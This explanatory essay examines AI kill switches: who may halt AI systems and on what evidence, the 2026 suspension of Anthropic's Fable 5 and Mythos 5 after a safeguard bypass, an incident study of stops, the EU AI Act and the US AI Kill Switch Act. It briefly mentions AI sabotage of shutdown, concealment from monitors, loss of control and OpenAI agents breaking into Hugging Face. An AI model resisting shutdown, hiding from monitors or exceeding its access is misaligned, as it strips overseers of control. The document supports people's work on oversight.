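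The number of people needed to use the switch should depend on how much harm a needless stop would do. Pausing the shop's bug-fixing agent does little harm, so any engineer on duty should be able to do it alone. Deleting its servers is harder to undo and could require two people. For an agent that runs hospital equipment, even a pause might require a second person, or a backup that takes over first. Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues, similarly requires fewer administrators to restrict a model than to lift the restrictions.

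### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound like only an engineering problem, when it is also a legal and institutional one. For any stop, he asks what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in making or contesting the decision. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, but in June 2026 three of the four were in dispute for the two models that Anthropic withdrew from all its users.

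Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

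Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

| Question | Escalator | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can people halt? | The moving steps | All access to the models, but not access by nationality |
| Who may halt it? | Anyone nearby | The government used export-control powers; Anthropic wanted a process set out in statute |
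| On what evidence? | A visible accident | A demonstrated way past the safeguards, with no specific national security finding made public |
| On whose knowledge? | Anybody's | The government and Anthropic disagreed about who should have the last word on safety |

The technical stop worked, but it was much broader than the order. The defenders using Mythos 5 lost access too. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its models back, and the government never published the directive, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

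Anthropic complied even though it disagreed, so the episode says little about an unwilling company or a system that resists.

### Who stops AI systems in practice

Automatic switches played a small part in the 1,213 incidents that Perez studied. In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the company behind the system withdrew it 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32 cases.

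In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, somebody could have used an existing one. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern reversed for agents, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. Giving somebody the authority to stop an agent would therefore often be useless unless somebody also had a duty to build the means of stopping it.

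Perez's "no stop" category includes cases where nobody pressed a button and cases where the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. For example, it includes a security robot that knocked over a small child in a shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

The coding of the incidents has limits. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without seeing each other's answers, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. The models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, if anything. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a stop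 had been feasible, the models agreed in 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32.

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing harder ones, and changed the classification of five. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. He has no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. The finding that most incidents had no stop is more certain because it also holds among the incidents on which the models agreed.

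### The European stop button

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The provider must build in this ability, and the organisation using the system must make sure that people actually oversee it. Another article requires that organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

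These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The shop's coding agent would probably fall outside the rules anyway, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment.

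Perez complains that Article 14, even where it applies, requires a button without settling who may order its use or on what evidence. The article also relies on a human supervisor, and people are poor at watching a process that almost never requires intervention. They may trust the machine when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Perez therefore thinks some systems should stop themselves and then call a person.

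### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create both a duty to build a switch and a power to order its use. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
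- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions each year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

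The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

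None of these counts as a covered incident if it happens during structured testing. The company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Breaking the general rules could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

Anadolu Agency reports that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government a switch, and officials could then inspect the company's systems to confirm that it had complied. This avoids creating a central switch that an attacker could seize, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that it still depends on private companies cooperating.

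According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) reported that they face an "uphill battle" over AI laws, partly because President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry. Trump had also threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that Trump might have to reconsider his position on AI laws because they have support in both parties.

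### The argument over the Act

Supporters say no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress should settle this "before a crisis forces the question". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win more customers. Lieu's office adds that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had no better legal authority.

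Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks it "far more likely" that officials would misuse the power or create new problems. He worries that a government that can switch off a communications technology can threaten free speech. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better, while Chinese developers would not have to follow the law. According to the article, Congress dropped a proposal for an internet kill switch in 2010 partly because of similar fears about speech and because central control would create a single point of failure.

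Reason also describes concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *just before hugging face breach ai kill switch bill was introduced*, 2026).

Thierer's doubt about speed is well founded. Officials would have to consult two other parts of the government and determine that an incident had already occurred before giving an order, while the attack on Hugging Face took about two days. The duty to maintain a switch could still help, because a company could use its switch without waiting for an order.

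The draft bill fits neither of that summer's incidents well, although Lieu's office claims that it addresses the problems behind both. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone. With Fable 5, researchers had found a way past the safeguards, but the system had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, so the Commerce Department would probably still have needed its export law. But the draft may also give officials too much discretion over agents that merely misread their instructions, because "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary mistakes.

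Some politicians would give the government no control over the switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, as saying that the companies that own the models should control it. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Kennedy planned his own bill. His approach would prevent officials from abusing the switch, but it would leave the decision to those who would lose the most revenue from a shutdown. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican in the House, supports requiring developers to have a switch but opposes a moratorium on AI development.

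### Appeals and restarts

An appeal can correct a wrongful stop, but it can also let a dangerous system keep running until the appeal is decided. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

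A company with a strong case might therefore spend a week shut down before the department answered. It might also be tempted to ignore the order. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from the system could lose more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. The draft partly addresses this by letting the government ask a court to intervene.

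It has no rule for when a system may restart. The conditions for restarting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 emerged while the models were offline. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that the researchers had demonstrated, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Perez, current stop rules almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return tied to evidence.

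The shop could write its own conditions in advance:

- Somebody has found out why the agent stopped, or established that the order was false.
- The company has replaced any key or credential that an attacker may hold.
- The engineer has dealt with scripts and servers the agent left running.
- A person who did not ask for the restart has approved it, and the agent begins with reduced access.

These checks keep the agent off for longer after a false stop. If they take four hours and a thief with one stolen key sends two false orders a day, the agent is off for a third of the time. The company should therefore cancel a key as soon as it discovers the misuse, which still leaves the other holders able to stop the agent. Skipping the checks to save time would be riskier, because an attacker could trigger a false stop to exploit a hurried restart.
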